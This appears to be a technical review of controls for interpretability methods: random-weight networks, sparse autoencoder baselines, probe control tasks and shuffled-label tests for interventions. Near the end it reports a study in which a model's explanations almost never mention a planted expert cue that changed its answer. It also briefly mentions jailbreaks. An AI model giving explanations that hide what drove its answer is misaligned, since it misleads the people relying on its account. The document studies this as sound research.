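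A saliency map marks the parts of an input, usually an image's pixels, that most affect a network's output. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues argued in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that the map should change when the network's weights change. Their simplest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The sensitivity of f to its two inputs is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. In real networks, they randomised all the weights at once, then cumulatively layer by layer, and finally in one layer at a time. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some methods, including Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, produced maps that did not depend on the weights.

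*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the outcome of a randomisation test also depends on the pictures. If a picture contains a single object, maps from a trained and a random network may both trace its outline, because that is where the edges are. The researchers therefore made pictures with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. The maps now highlighted the object that determined the label and looked different from a random network's maps. Guided and ordinary backpropagation both passed this version of the test. A method can therefore fail a randomisation test because the task gives a trained network's map no reason to look different from a random network's.

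In 2023, Bricken and colleagues applied the control to SAEs by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their one-layer language model, which keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys their arrangement. An SAE trained on the shuffled model had many latents for single tokens, such as "span" and "file". Other latents were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code, and the researchers could not find a sensible interpretation for them. Auto-interpretability scores also differed between the trained and shuffled models. The researchers concluded that learning had given the activations a richer structure than the distribution of tokens alone would.

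### Five versions of the same language model

Heap and colleagues repeated the comparison on deeper networks and got a less reassuring answer. They used Pythia, a family of language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model begins by looking up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and then passes the vectors through a series of layers, or blocks. The versions differ in which of these parts keep what they learned:

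| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Trained | Gaussian noise with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised throughout | Gaussian noise, matched in the same way | Gaussian noise, matched in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Trained |

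In the three random networks, a token still has the same embedding wherever it occurs. The noise control changes the embedding at each occurrence, so the network receives no information about the text, and auto-interpretability scores should be at chance.

Heap and colleagues trained Top-k SAEs on 100 million tokens of web text, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time. They covered every layer of the small models and every fourth layer of the largest. They drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote an explanation of each. The same model was then given texts with some tokens marked, and judged from the explanation whether the latent was active on the marked tokens. The score is the chance that it ranks a correctly marked text above a wrongly marked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

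In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random networks overlapped across the layers, while the noise control stayed near chance. The random networks' reconstruction measures were also broadly closer to the trained network's than to the control's. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random networks scored relatively low, and the gap between them and the trained network narrowed as the models grew. The pattern held in several checks, including tests with SAEs trained on a billion tokens and with dictionaries of other sizes.

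Researchers often replace a model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text. A random network predicts text very badly with either set of activations, so this measure can't be used to compare it with a trained network.

The re-randomised networks resembled the trained one more closely than the step-0 network did. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because training changes the size of the weights, and their matched noise preserves the trained size. An auditor who compared a trained network only with step 0 could therefore mistake an effect of larger weights for an effect of what the weights encode.

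### What the random networks' latents respond to

The latents differ more than their scores do. In the step-0 version of the largest model, one latent was active on the token "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Its written explanation mentioned "people who train others", which makes the latent sound more meaningful than it is. With random blocks and trained embeddings, another latent responded to the token "lat" in a newspaper's web address, in "superlativeness" and in the surname Dovlatov. In the trained network, however, a latent from layer 8 responded to phrases about economic development.

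To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens:

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the latent's activity that falls on token t, in the texts that activate the latent most. The entropy is zero if all the activity is on one token, and log₂ 8, or 3 bits, if it is spread evenly over eight tokens.

In the trained networks, average entropy rose with depth. In the random networks it tended to stay low, so their latents did not become less tied to particular tokens in later layers. The noise control had high entropy throughout because its latents were active on unrelated tokens, so high entropy alone is not a sign of quality. In the random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained network had latents that were active on many different tokens and still matched their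 explanations.

Heap and colleagues regard the measure as preliminary. It does not distinguish a latent that responds to every "bank" from one that responds to "bank" only in texts about rivers. Both have an entropy of zero, although the second requires the network to use context. To tell them apart, an auditor would have to compare a latent's responses to different occurrences of the same token.

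### Why a random network has readable latents

Text is already sparse before a network processes it, since any given word is absent from most positions. Suppose the vectors entering a layer have the form x = Dz, where the columns of D are feature directions and z lists how active each feature is, with most entries zero. If the layer multiplies x by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed from D to WD, but z is the same, so the output is as sparse as the input. An SAE could find the new directions, and its latents would be active in the same places as before.

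Real layers are nonlinear, and Heap and colleagues found signs that random ones also add sparseness. They generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. SAEs could describe these data much more sparsely than Gaussian data with the same mean and standard deviation. The difference was much smaller after both data sets passed through a small random network, which suggests that the network's output is fairly sparse whatever the input. It isn't clear whether the text or the random layers contribute more to the readable latents in Pythia.

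The number of latents may also contribute. At 64 latents per dimension, the SAE for the largest model has about 262,000 latents, roughly five for every token in Pythia's vocabulary, while the SAE for the smallest model has fewer latents than there are tokens. This would fit the narrowing gap between trained and random networks, but it can't be the whole explanation. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SAEs with only two latents per dimension and four active at a time had similar auto-interpretability scores, even though they reconstructed the activations much less well.

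The scores can still be correct, since the "trainers" latent is active on "trainers" and someone who knows that can predict its activity. But a high average score does not show that the SAE has found something the network learned to compute, because SAEs trained on randomised networks get similar scores. We can conclude little about any particular latent from this similarity. Heap and colleagues do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks, and the entropy results suggest that they do find more.

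The control separates trained from random networks more easily when the property being measured cannot be identified from single tokens. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) also scored single latents from SAEs on the chess network. They found the latent that best detects each of the 768 combinations of a piece and a square, then averaged the F1 scores. Heap and colleagues report that SAEs extracted far more of this structure from the trained network than from one with random weights. They suggest that useful concepts in chess need not be rare in the way that words are, so sparseness in the input helps less. The network also has to work out the board from the moves, which probably matters too.

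Other analyses also give clearly different results for trained and random networks. *Transformer Connectomics* (2026) maps the connections between attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens. In trained GPT-2 small, some heads act as hubs, and their role varies with depth. In a random network, the mapped connections are weak and uniform.

### Turning the comparison into a test

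*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison into a surrogate test, using random networks in place of surrogate data. Twenty random networks are enough to get a p-value as low as 0.048.

The paper applies the test to probes on two language models, BERT and Pythia-160M, with 100 random networks each time:

| What the probe reads | What the null randomises | Result against guessing | Result against random networks |
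|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a film review is positive | All of BERT | Every layer far above | No layer significantly above |
| Part of speech of each word | All of BERT | Large effects | Only middle layers significantly above |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia's blocks, with embeddings kept | Far above, even at the embeddings | Final layers significantly above |

The sentiment result is less surprising given that the probe reads the average of all the vectors in a text. If a random network keeps different words apart, this average works much like a list of the words used, and words such as "awful" are strong clues to sentiment. The trained network's advantage did grow in later layers, so the test is no evidence that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Likewise, layers that fail the part-of-speech test may contain plenty of information about parts of speech, because the test measures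 only what training adds, and much of this information is already present in the embeddings.

The control can also be misread in the experiment on places, because a layer could beat it while making location harder to read than it was in the embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Random blocks lowered that to about 38%, which is the null the trained network is compared with. The trained network's final layers were about 25 standard deviations above this null, but a layer at 42% would also beat it. If the claim is that the network builds a map of the world, its layers should beat the embeddings as well as the random network.

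For SAEs, most of the compute goes into repeating the training, because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours on one processor to train each SAE, so 20 random networks would take about ten days. Several other nulls in the Dead Salmons paper, such as rotating the activations or shuffling labels, need at most one pass through the network.

### Four ways for an explanation to fail

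*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four kinds of failure, and a comparison with random networks is useful for only some of them:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Can random networks reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result changes with the seed, data or settings, or comes from many uncorrected tests | Partly, if the researcher repeats the entire search on each network |
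| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the chosen kind fits badly | No, but the remaining error does |
| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | No |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | For example, a probe can read a concept, and the researcher reports that the network computes it | Often |

The paper illustrates non-identifiability with a tiny system. An input X is 0 or 1. Two units, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. If a researcher switches off B, the output is still correct, so A seems to explain the behaviour. If she switches off A instead, B seems to explain it equally well. A random system would seldom copy its input correctly, so both explanations would pass the control. To rule them out, she has to set one unit by hand. If she sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, which would not happen if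 only B mattered. The same experiment on B rules out the explanation that relies on A alone.

### Networks that learned something else

Random weights are a weak control for claims about what a network learned, because they remove everything that training produces. A network trained on a different task is a stricter control. *PhysSAE* (2026) uses both controls to study networks that solve equations from physics. For most equations, the null consists of five untrained networks and 15 trained on other equations, each with its own SAE. A result counts if it exceeds the 95th percentile of these 20. The paper rejects a simpler control that shuffles a concept's values across points in space, because every smooth concept passes it, just as smooth recordings do better than shuffled ones.

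This threshold is slightly more lenient than it seems. With 20 values, the 95th percentile is normally just above the second largest, so a result can pass even if one null network scored higher. In that case, the surrogate formula gives p = 2/21, or about 0.095.

Changing the training data can also narrow a claim. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares small language models with recordings of people's brain responses to language. Comparing them with random-weight models shows whether training improves the match beyond what the architecture, tokenisation and fitted readout already provide, but not which part of the training matters. To test that, the study compares models trained on simple stories with models trained on computer code, and treats both identically.

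### Freezing part of the dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues left the language model unchanged and restricted what the SAE could learn, to test whether its scores depend on learned latents. They used three versions of this control. In the frozen decoder, each latent has a fixed random decoder direction, while the encoder is trained freely. In the soft-frozen decoder, each direction can change during training but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. In the frozen encoder, the encoder weights stay at their random initial values, and only the activation thresholds and the decoder are trained.

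The main results come from BatchTopK SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and about 160 active at a time:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The paper's abstract compares the baselines with trained SAEs at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline scores come from different baselines. The probing score is the frozen decoder's, and the editing score is the soft-frozen decoder's. The abstract doesn't name the baseline for the interpretability score, but elsewhere the paper gives 0.88 for the soft-frozen decoder. No baseline in the table matches the trained SAE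 on every measure. The frozen decoder comes close on probing but falls well behind on editing, while the soft-frozen decoder does the opposite.

The editing task is to change one fact about a subject and leave the others alone, for example by making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that people there speak French. The score averages success at the change and success at leaving the other facts intact, so an edit that does nothing can score about 0.5. In one baseline run on Llama-3-8B, the SAE explained none of the variance and its probing accuracy was exactly chance, yet it scored 0.485 on editing, against 0.527 for the trained SAE. Even the trained SAE hardly edits at all on that model, so the small gap is no evidence that random latents are as good as learned ones. On Gemma's layer 12, the frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's editing performance,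 measured from 0.5.

Trained SAEs also did better more often than the headline figures suggest. Across two models and several SAE designs, Korznikov and colleagues made 30 comparisons on each measure. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each comparison used only three seeds, so a difference that was not statistically significant could still be real.

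### Is the soft-frozen decoder random?

The soft-frozen decoder gives the most striking results, so it matters how much this decoder can learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature direction lying within cosine 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starting directions is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. A latent therefore almost certainly can't point exactly at such a feature, and they conclude that the good scores can't come from learned directions.

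But a latent can point partly at a feature. Let s be its random start and f a feature direction, both of length one and perpendicular to each other, as random directions in 2,304 dimensions nearly are. The vector

d = 0.8s + 0.6f

also has length one, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Its cosine with s is 0.8, so the constraint allows it, and its cosine with f is 0.6. That is nearly 29 times the standard deviation for random directions in this space. If the latent starts with a cosine of 0.09 to the feature, which is typical of the nearest start, it can reach about 0.67. By the 0.7 criterion that Paulo and Belrose used to match latents between seeds, this would only just fail to count as the same direction. Every latent can make such a move, so the baseline has a great deal of room to learn.

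Tighter constraints test how much this room matters. At a minimum cosine of 0.95, a latent can reach a cosine of only √(1 − 0.95²) ≈ 0.31 with a perpendicular feature. Variance explained fell to 0.691, but probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681, so most of the performance doesn't require large tilts. But small tilts can add up. If ten equally active latents each have a cosine of 0.31 with a feature and are otherwise unrelated, their feature parts add to 3.1, while their random parts partly cancel and come to about 3.0, giving the sum a cosine of about 0.72 with the feature. A group of latents could represent a feature fairly well even when no single latent does, and the editing task allows changes to many latents at once.

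Both decoder baselines still train the encoder without restriction. The encoder determines when a latent is active, and interpretability and probing scores depend on this. The frozen decoder's directions also contain some information about the real activations. For the 0.692 probing accuracy in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew them from a Gaussian distribution with the covariance of the real activations. With directions drawn uniformly instead, probing accuracy was 0.669.

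For claims about where latents are active, the frozen encoder is the stricter baseline, and it does worse. Only about 30% of its latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, and its probing accuracy was 0.638, still well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, and the benchmark picks the best one. Probing accuracy from a single selected latent is therefore weak evidence that the latents were learned, unless it clearly beats this baseline.

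Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of SAEs in general. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and reporting the gap on each measure separately. Their results from early training also give some reason to take the baselines seriously. After 5% of training, most of one SAE's decoder directions had barely moved from their random starting points, yet it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end.

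### Which randomisation to use

The possible nulls differ mainly in how much they keep:

| What the auditor randomises or replaces | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| All weights, as before training | Does the pattern require training at all? |
| All weights, with their size and spread preserved | Does it require a particular arrangement of weights, and not just larger ones? |
| The blocks, with trained embeddings kept | Do the later layers add anything to the embeddings? |
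| One block | Does the pattern depend on what this block learned? |
| The embedding at every occurrence of a token | What does the method return when the network receives no text? |
| The final network, replaced by a checkpoint from partway through training | When does the pattern appear? |
| The network, replaced by one trained on other data or another task | Does it depend on what the network learned, or would any training do? |
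| The SAE's decoder directions | Does the score require learned directions? |
| The SAE's encoder weights | Does it require learned patterns of activity? |

To test the latent that responds to Arabic script, an auditor could first randomise the blocks and keep the trained embeddings. If a similar latent appears, the embeddings may already group Arabic tokens together, so the later layers need not have learned to. She could then randomise the embeddings too. If the latent still appears, the grouping must come from the text, perhaps because random attention heads mix each token with its neighbours, which in Arabic text are mostly Arabic. If it disappears, the trained embeddings are the likely source.

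## Shuffle the labels when testing probes and interventions

Researchers fit a probe to labelled activations, so its accuracy depends on both the network and the fitting procedure. To find out how much the procedure contributes, an auditor can keep the network and text fixed and make the labels meaningless. The same control works for interventions, in which a researcher fits a direction or mapping and uses it to change what the network does.

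### Permutation tests in neural decoding

Suppose a neuroscientist records neurons while a monkey looks at faces and houses, then trains a classifier to tell from the activity which one the monkey saw. The classifier gets 24 of 40 held-out trials right. Random guessing would do at least as well about 13% of the time. That figure assumes independent trials and a single test set, and many experiments have neither.

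A permutation test doesn't need a formula for chance performance. The researcher shuffles the labels among the trials, trains a new classifier on the shuffled labels, tests it in the same way, and repeats this many times. The rest is an ordinary surrogate test, so she has to retrain the classifier for every shuffle, and shuffling only the test labels isn't enough.

The shuffle also has to match how the experimenter assigned the labels. Suppose the monkey sees eight blocks of 20 trials, four with faces and four with houses, in random order. Recordings drift, so trials from the same block resemble one another. If the researcher trains on half of each block and tests on the other half, the classifier can identify the block, and therefore the stimulus, even if the neurons respond the same way to faces and houses. Shuffling single trials mixes the labels within each block, so identifying the block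 no longer helps. The shuffled classifiers then score about 50%, and the real classifier's higher score can be mistaken for evidence that the neurons distinguish faces from houses.

Shuffling whole blocks solves this problem, because recognising the block helps just as much with shuffled labels as with the real ones. There are 70 ways to assign four of eight blocks to faces. Swapping the two labels everywhere leaves the accuracy unchanged, so the real labelling always ties with at least one other, and p can't be lower than 2/70, about 0.03. If the experimenter had shown all the faces before all the houses, no shuffle could separate the stimulus from the passage of time. For labels that change continuously, such as an animal's position, researchers often shift the whole series in time by a random interval, which keeps it smooth.

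The same problem arises with text because tokens from one document share a topic and an author. If a label applies to a whole document, an auditor should shuffle labels between documents and keep each document entirely in either the training or the test data.

Selecting neurons can also inflate a classifier's measured accuracy. If 1,000 neurons carry no information about the stimulus, the one that best separates 20 face trials from 20 house trials will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the labels. A researcher who picks the best neurons using all 40 trials and then sets some aside for testing has already used the test trials to choose the neurons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions that such non-independent analyses produced spuriously large correlations between brain activity and behaviour. Shuffling the labels before the selection step reveals the problem, because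 classifiers trained on shuffled labels also score well. But the score with the real labels remains inflated, so the researcher still needs separate data to estimate the true accuracy.

### Control tasks for probes

An ordinary shuffle is a weak test for probes on words. It gives every occurrence of a word its own random label, so there is nothing to learn and any probe will be near chance on new text. But with the real labels, a probe can predict parts of speech quite well just by identifying each word and memorising its usual tag.

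Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a control task that a probe can learn by memorising. They gave each distinct word one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and used that tag wherever the word occurred. Each tag was about as common as in the real task. To do well, a probe must identify each word from the model's activations and remember its arbitrary tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

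They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same, with 40% dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags, but 21.6 points better on the random ones. Its high accuracy is therefore much weaker evidence that ELMo makes parts of speech easy to read. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not help here. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units barely lowered accuracy and raised selectivity considerably.

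Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but its selectivity was higher (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes on that layer use it to predict the tag. The first layer's higher accuracy may therefore not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

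### Objections and refinements

Selectivity doesn't measure how much of the accuracy comes from the network's knowledge of grammar, because the real and control tasks differ in difficulty. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a control task removes ambiguity. "Walk" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task gives it only one random tag, so the control may be fairly trivial and unlike natural language.

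Hewitt and Liang's second task was to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. The control randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. This isn't evidence that ELMo lacks syntax, because learning which of three rules a word follows may be easier than parsing a sentence.

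Control accuracy also depends on the representation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that for all three probing methods, control accuracy was substantially lower with a random model than with the trained one. The paper's own method appeared to be the worst of the three when judged by selectivity, but its other tests indicated the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean that the probe is too powerful, or that the network makes individual words easy to recognise.

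Later methods measure the probe's effort more directly. One approach plots accuracy against the complexity of the probe. Another measures how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. The probe predicts each label after training on the earlier ones, and the cost is

L = −Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ, earlier examples)

where yᵢ is the label and hᵢ the activation vector. A correct label to which the probe gave a probability of 0.5 costs one bit, while one with a probability of 0.99 costs about 0.015 bits. A probe that memorises has to pay for nearly every new word, because nothing it has seen predicts that word's label. A probe that can read the property from the activations soon pays very little. This penalises memorising without requiring the researcher to choose a size for the probe in advance.

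None of these methods has fully replaced control tasks. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses a control task for part-of-speech probes, and Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a baseline for probing. These methods also don't test whether the network uses the information a probe decodes. Researchers test that with interventions, which need their own label controls.

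### Interventions can learn arbitrary outputs

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, extended control tasks to interventions. One of their 29 tasks uses pairs of sentences such as "The author near the senators", which should continue with "is", and "The authors near the senators", which should continue with "are". To test whether a direction carries the difference, they change the activation vector b of one sentence using the vector s of the other:

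b′ = b + ((s − b)·a) a

Here a is a vector of length one. The formula replaces the part of b along a with the corresponding part of s and leaves the rest of b unchanged. The effect is the change in the log odds of the other sentence's continuation.

There are several ways to find a. A linear probe finds a direction that separates the two kinds of sentence. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead adjusts the direction until the intervention makes the model produce the desired word. Because DAS optimises the model's output, it might create an effect that has little to do with grammar. As a control, Arora and colleagues kept the two groups of sentences but replaced the continuations with the arbitrary words "dog" and "give". Selectivity is again the real effect minus the control effect. These are the averages for the language model Pythia-6.9B:

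| How the direction was found | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the group averages | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect, but subtracting the control removes about three quarters of it, and the probe's direction then scores higher. (Selectivity can exceed the effect when the intervention makes the arbitrary word less likely.) Arora and colleagues also found effects with DAS in a newly initialised model. A single direction thus gives an optimiser enough freedom to produce much of the effect, and more flexible mappings give it more freedom.

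### When any network matches any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) studies how far this freedom goes in causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher fits an alignment map, an invertible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assigns some of the coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. She then runs the network on two inputs, replaces one variable's coordinates in the first run with those from the second, maps the result back to activations and lets the network finish. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of trials in which the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same replacement.

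One of their tasks is to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Swapping in the other value should change the answer to "Kristi".

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, a network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for that task if the alignment map can be any invertible function. The main conditions are that different inputs produce different activations and that every layer has some activation vector leading to each possible output. A flexible enough map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variable for that input, and put it in the assigned coordinates. After the swap, the inverse map can produce an activation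 vector that leads to the required answer. Because the map itself carries out the algorithm, the perfect score is not evidence that the network does.

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it doesn't cover networks with random weights, which Sutter and colleagues tested by experiment. They used Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest learned to complete the sentences. With a nonlinear alignment map, interchange accuracy was 100% for randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. With a linear map, accuracy followed the model's own performance more closely and came near 100% only at the end.

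Flexible maps can also erase differences between layers. In a small network trained to judge whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation (both equal or both unequal), linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, but nonlinear maps showed no such decline. A researcher using only linear maps might conclude that the third layer no longer holds the variables, when they may only be harder to reach linearly. Flexible maps did not always succeed, however. For an algorithm that first copies one of the vectors, accuracy stayed around 50% with every map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to the limited capacity of their nonlinear map.

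They don't propose a fixed restriction on alignment maps. They suggest that linear maps may be advisable if there is reason to believe that the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, the researcher has to weigh the map's accuracy against its complexity, and they know of no principled way to do this. *CausalGym* also shows that restricting the maps to linear ones isn't sufficient, since DAS is linear and still learned arbitrary outputs.

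Testing on new examples provides a further check. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low, so the map had evidently learned something about particular names. An ordinary split into training and test sentences had not revealed this because the same names occurred in both.

### A direction fitted to shuffled labels

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) used a shuffled-label control to study whether a language model, when explaining its answer, reuses a cue in the prompt that changed the answer. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and a cue, which was a sentence reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In Llama-3.2-3B, the cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 63.8 percentage points, but only 0.43% of the explanations mentioned it.

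Eftekharizadeh recorded the activations at the end of each question under two cues, each naming a different wrong option, and subtracted one vector from the other. Fitting these differences gave a vector β for each option letter, so that changing the cue from A to C should change the activations by about β_C − β_A. On questions left out of the fit, the vectors explained 95% of the variation in the differences, so the cue was easy to recover.

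To test whether the explanation depends on this direction, Eftekharizadeh scaled it to a vector v of length one and erased it from the activation vector h:

h′ = h − (h·v) v

The answer being explained stayed the same, so only the explanation could change. Eftekharizadeh measured the effect on the probabilities for the first word of the explanation and expressed it as a percentage of the effect of actually changing the cue.

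There were two controls. For the first, Eftekharizadeh randomly relabelled the options separately for every training question and fitted the vectors again, using the same activations and the same procedure. The second was a random direction drawn from a distribution with the same covariance as the activations. The results for Llama-3.2-3B, with three random draws of each control, were:

| Direction erased | Effect | Typical edit, relative to the real direction |
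|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the real labels | 0.28% | 1 |
| Fitted to shuffled labels | 0.17% to 0.22% | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Random, with matched covariance | −0.10% to −0.03% | About 1.9 |

The real direction had a larger effect than the random one in all three draws. With only the random control, this would have looked like evidence that the explanation uses the cue. But the shuffled directions reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect with edits of about the same size. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the shuffled control's share of the effect, including its margin of error, must be below 50%, so the result failed the test.

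The real labels may still have contributed something despite this failure, since the real direction's effect was reliably larger than the shuffled one's in two of the three draws. The shuffled directions may also retain some information about the cue, because they are combinations of the same activation differences. With at most seven options, the differences between the option vectors span no more than six dimensions, and most of the variation lies there. A shuffled direction is therefore likely to lie largely in the region that changes with the cue, so erasing it could also remove part of the cue. The control tests whether the direction for a particular pair of options matters more than others in that region, but it can't rule out that the region as a whole matters.

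The other models gave different results. Erasing the direction had no detectable effect in Qwen3-1.7B. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the component along the direction with its value under the other cue had a statistically detectable effect of about 0.01%, but the result failed the test. The same kind of replacement passed in Llama-3.2-1B, where the effect was 0.047% and the shuffled directions produced only 16% to 23% of it. But the shuffled edits were only about 0.36 to 0.39 times as large as the real one. If the effect grows in proportion to the edit, shuffled edits of equal size would have produced roughly 40% to 65% of the real effect, so it's unclear whether the result would still pass.

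Eftekharizadeh also tested whole activations in Qwen3-1.7B by copying them from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This moved the explanation's probabilities by 0.194 of the natural effect when the copied run had the original cue, and by 0.189 when it had a different one, so almost all of the effect came from the copying itself, regardless of the cue. Eftekharizadeh traced this effect to misaligned token positions. After the alignment was corrected, the difference between the two cues was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

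### A fair control for an intervention

An auditor can combine these lessons in one procedure:

1. Set aside test prompts that share no names, templates or source questions with the others.
2. Choose the layer, token position and kind of edit on the remaining prompts, then fix them.
3. Fit the direction to the real labels.
4. Shuffle the labels in the units in which they vary, such as whole questions, and fit a new direction with the same estimator at the same layer. Repeat this many times.
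5. Apply every direction to the test prompts with edits of the same size.
6. Compare the real effect with the distribution of shuffled effects, and report it relative to the effect of a real change in the prompt.

Erasing two directions of length one can change the activations by different amounts. If an activation vector has a component of 6 along the real direction and 2 along a shuffled one, erasing them changes the activations by 6 and 2. To match the edits, the auditor can reduce the larger one to a third of its size. Tripling the smaller one would push the component past zero, from 2 to −4, instead of erasing it. She can also compare the directions at several edit sizes, in case the effects don't grow in proportion to the edits.

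Three shuffles, as in Eftekharizadeh's study, can give a rough idea of how much the procedure contributes, but they can't produce a p-value below 1/4. Fitting another direction usually takes little compute, so hundreds of shuffles may be practical.

Separate test prompts matter because an effect seen while designing an experiment can disappear on new prompts. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.18% on the questions that Eftekharizadeh used to finalise the design, with an interval that excluded zero. On the test questions, the effect was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

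Random directions with matched covariance are a useful second control. They show whether an edit of the same size in a typical direction would have the same effect, whereas directions fitted to shuffled labels show what the fitting procedure can achieve without the correct labels.

### What a passed control leaves open

If the real direction clearly does better than the shuffled ones, its effect depends on having the right labels. But shuffling also breaks the link to anything else that varies with the label. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, changing the cue also changed whether the expert agreed with the answer the model had to explain. A direction for agreement could pass the test without carrying information about which option the expert named. To separate the two, the auditor needs prompts in which one changes and the other stays the same.

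Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a model's refusal of harmful requests to show which claims each kind of evidence supports. An accurate probe supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from a layer, and a successful intervention that changing the activations there changes refusal under the conditions tested. The intervention doesn't establish that the researcher has found *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to get around refusals).

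Even if an edit fails its control, the network may still use the information. It may do so at several token positions at once, in a nonlinear form, or in a part of the activations that the edit didn't touch. Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only that the experiments did not establish that explanations use the cue.

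## Check predictions against the system itself

The controls so far help judge how much of a result the method could have produced by itself. A result that passes them may still describe the studied system badly. An auditor can test this by deriving a prediction from the result and comparing it with a measurement the analysis didn't use. Vision researchers could do this for sparse coding because physiologists had recorded from simple cells long before anyone ran the method on photographs.

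### Comparing whole distributions

It is easy to find a few learned filters that look like a few cells, and much harder to match the whole range of cells. In 1998, van Hateren and van der Schaaf, in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, made the harder comparison. They ran ICA on patches of 18 by 18 pixels from 4,212 photographs of woods, open landscapes and towns, and compared the filters with published measurements from macaques:

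| Property | ICA filters and simple cells | p-value for a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Range of spatial frequencies passed (bandwidth) | Similar | Above 0.26 |
| Range of orientations passed | Similar | Above 0.18 |
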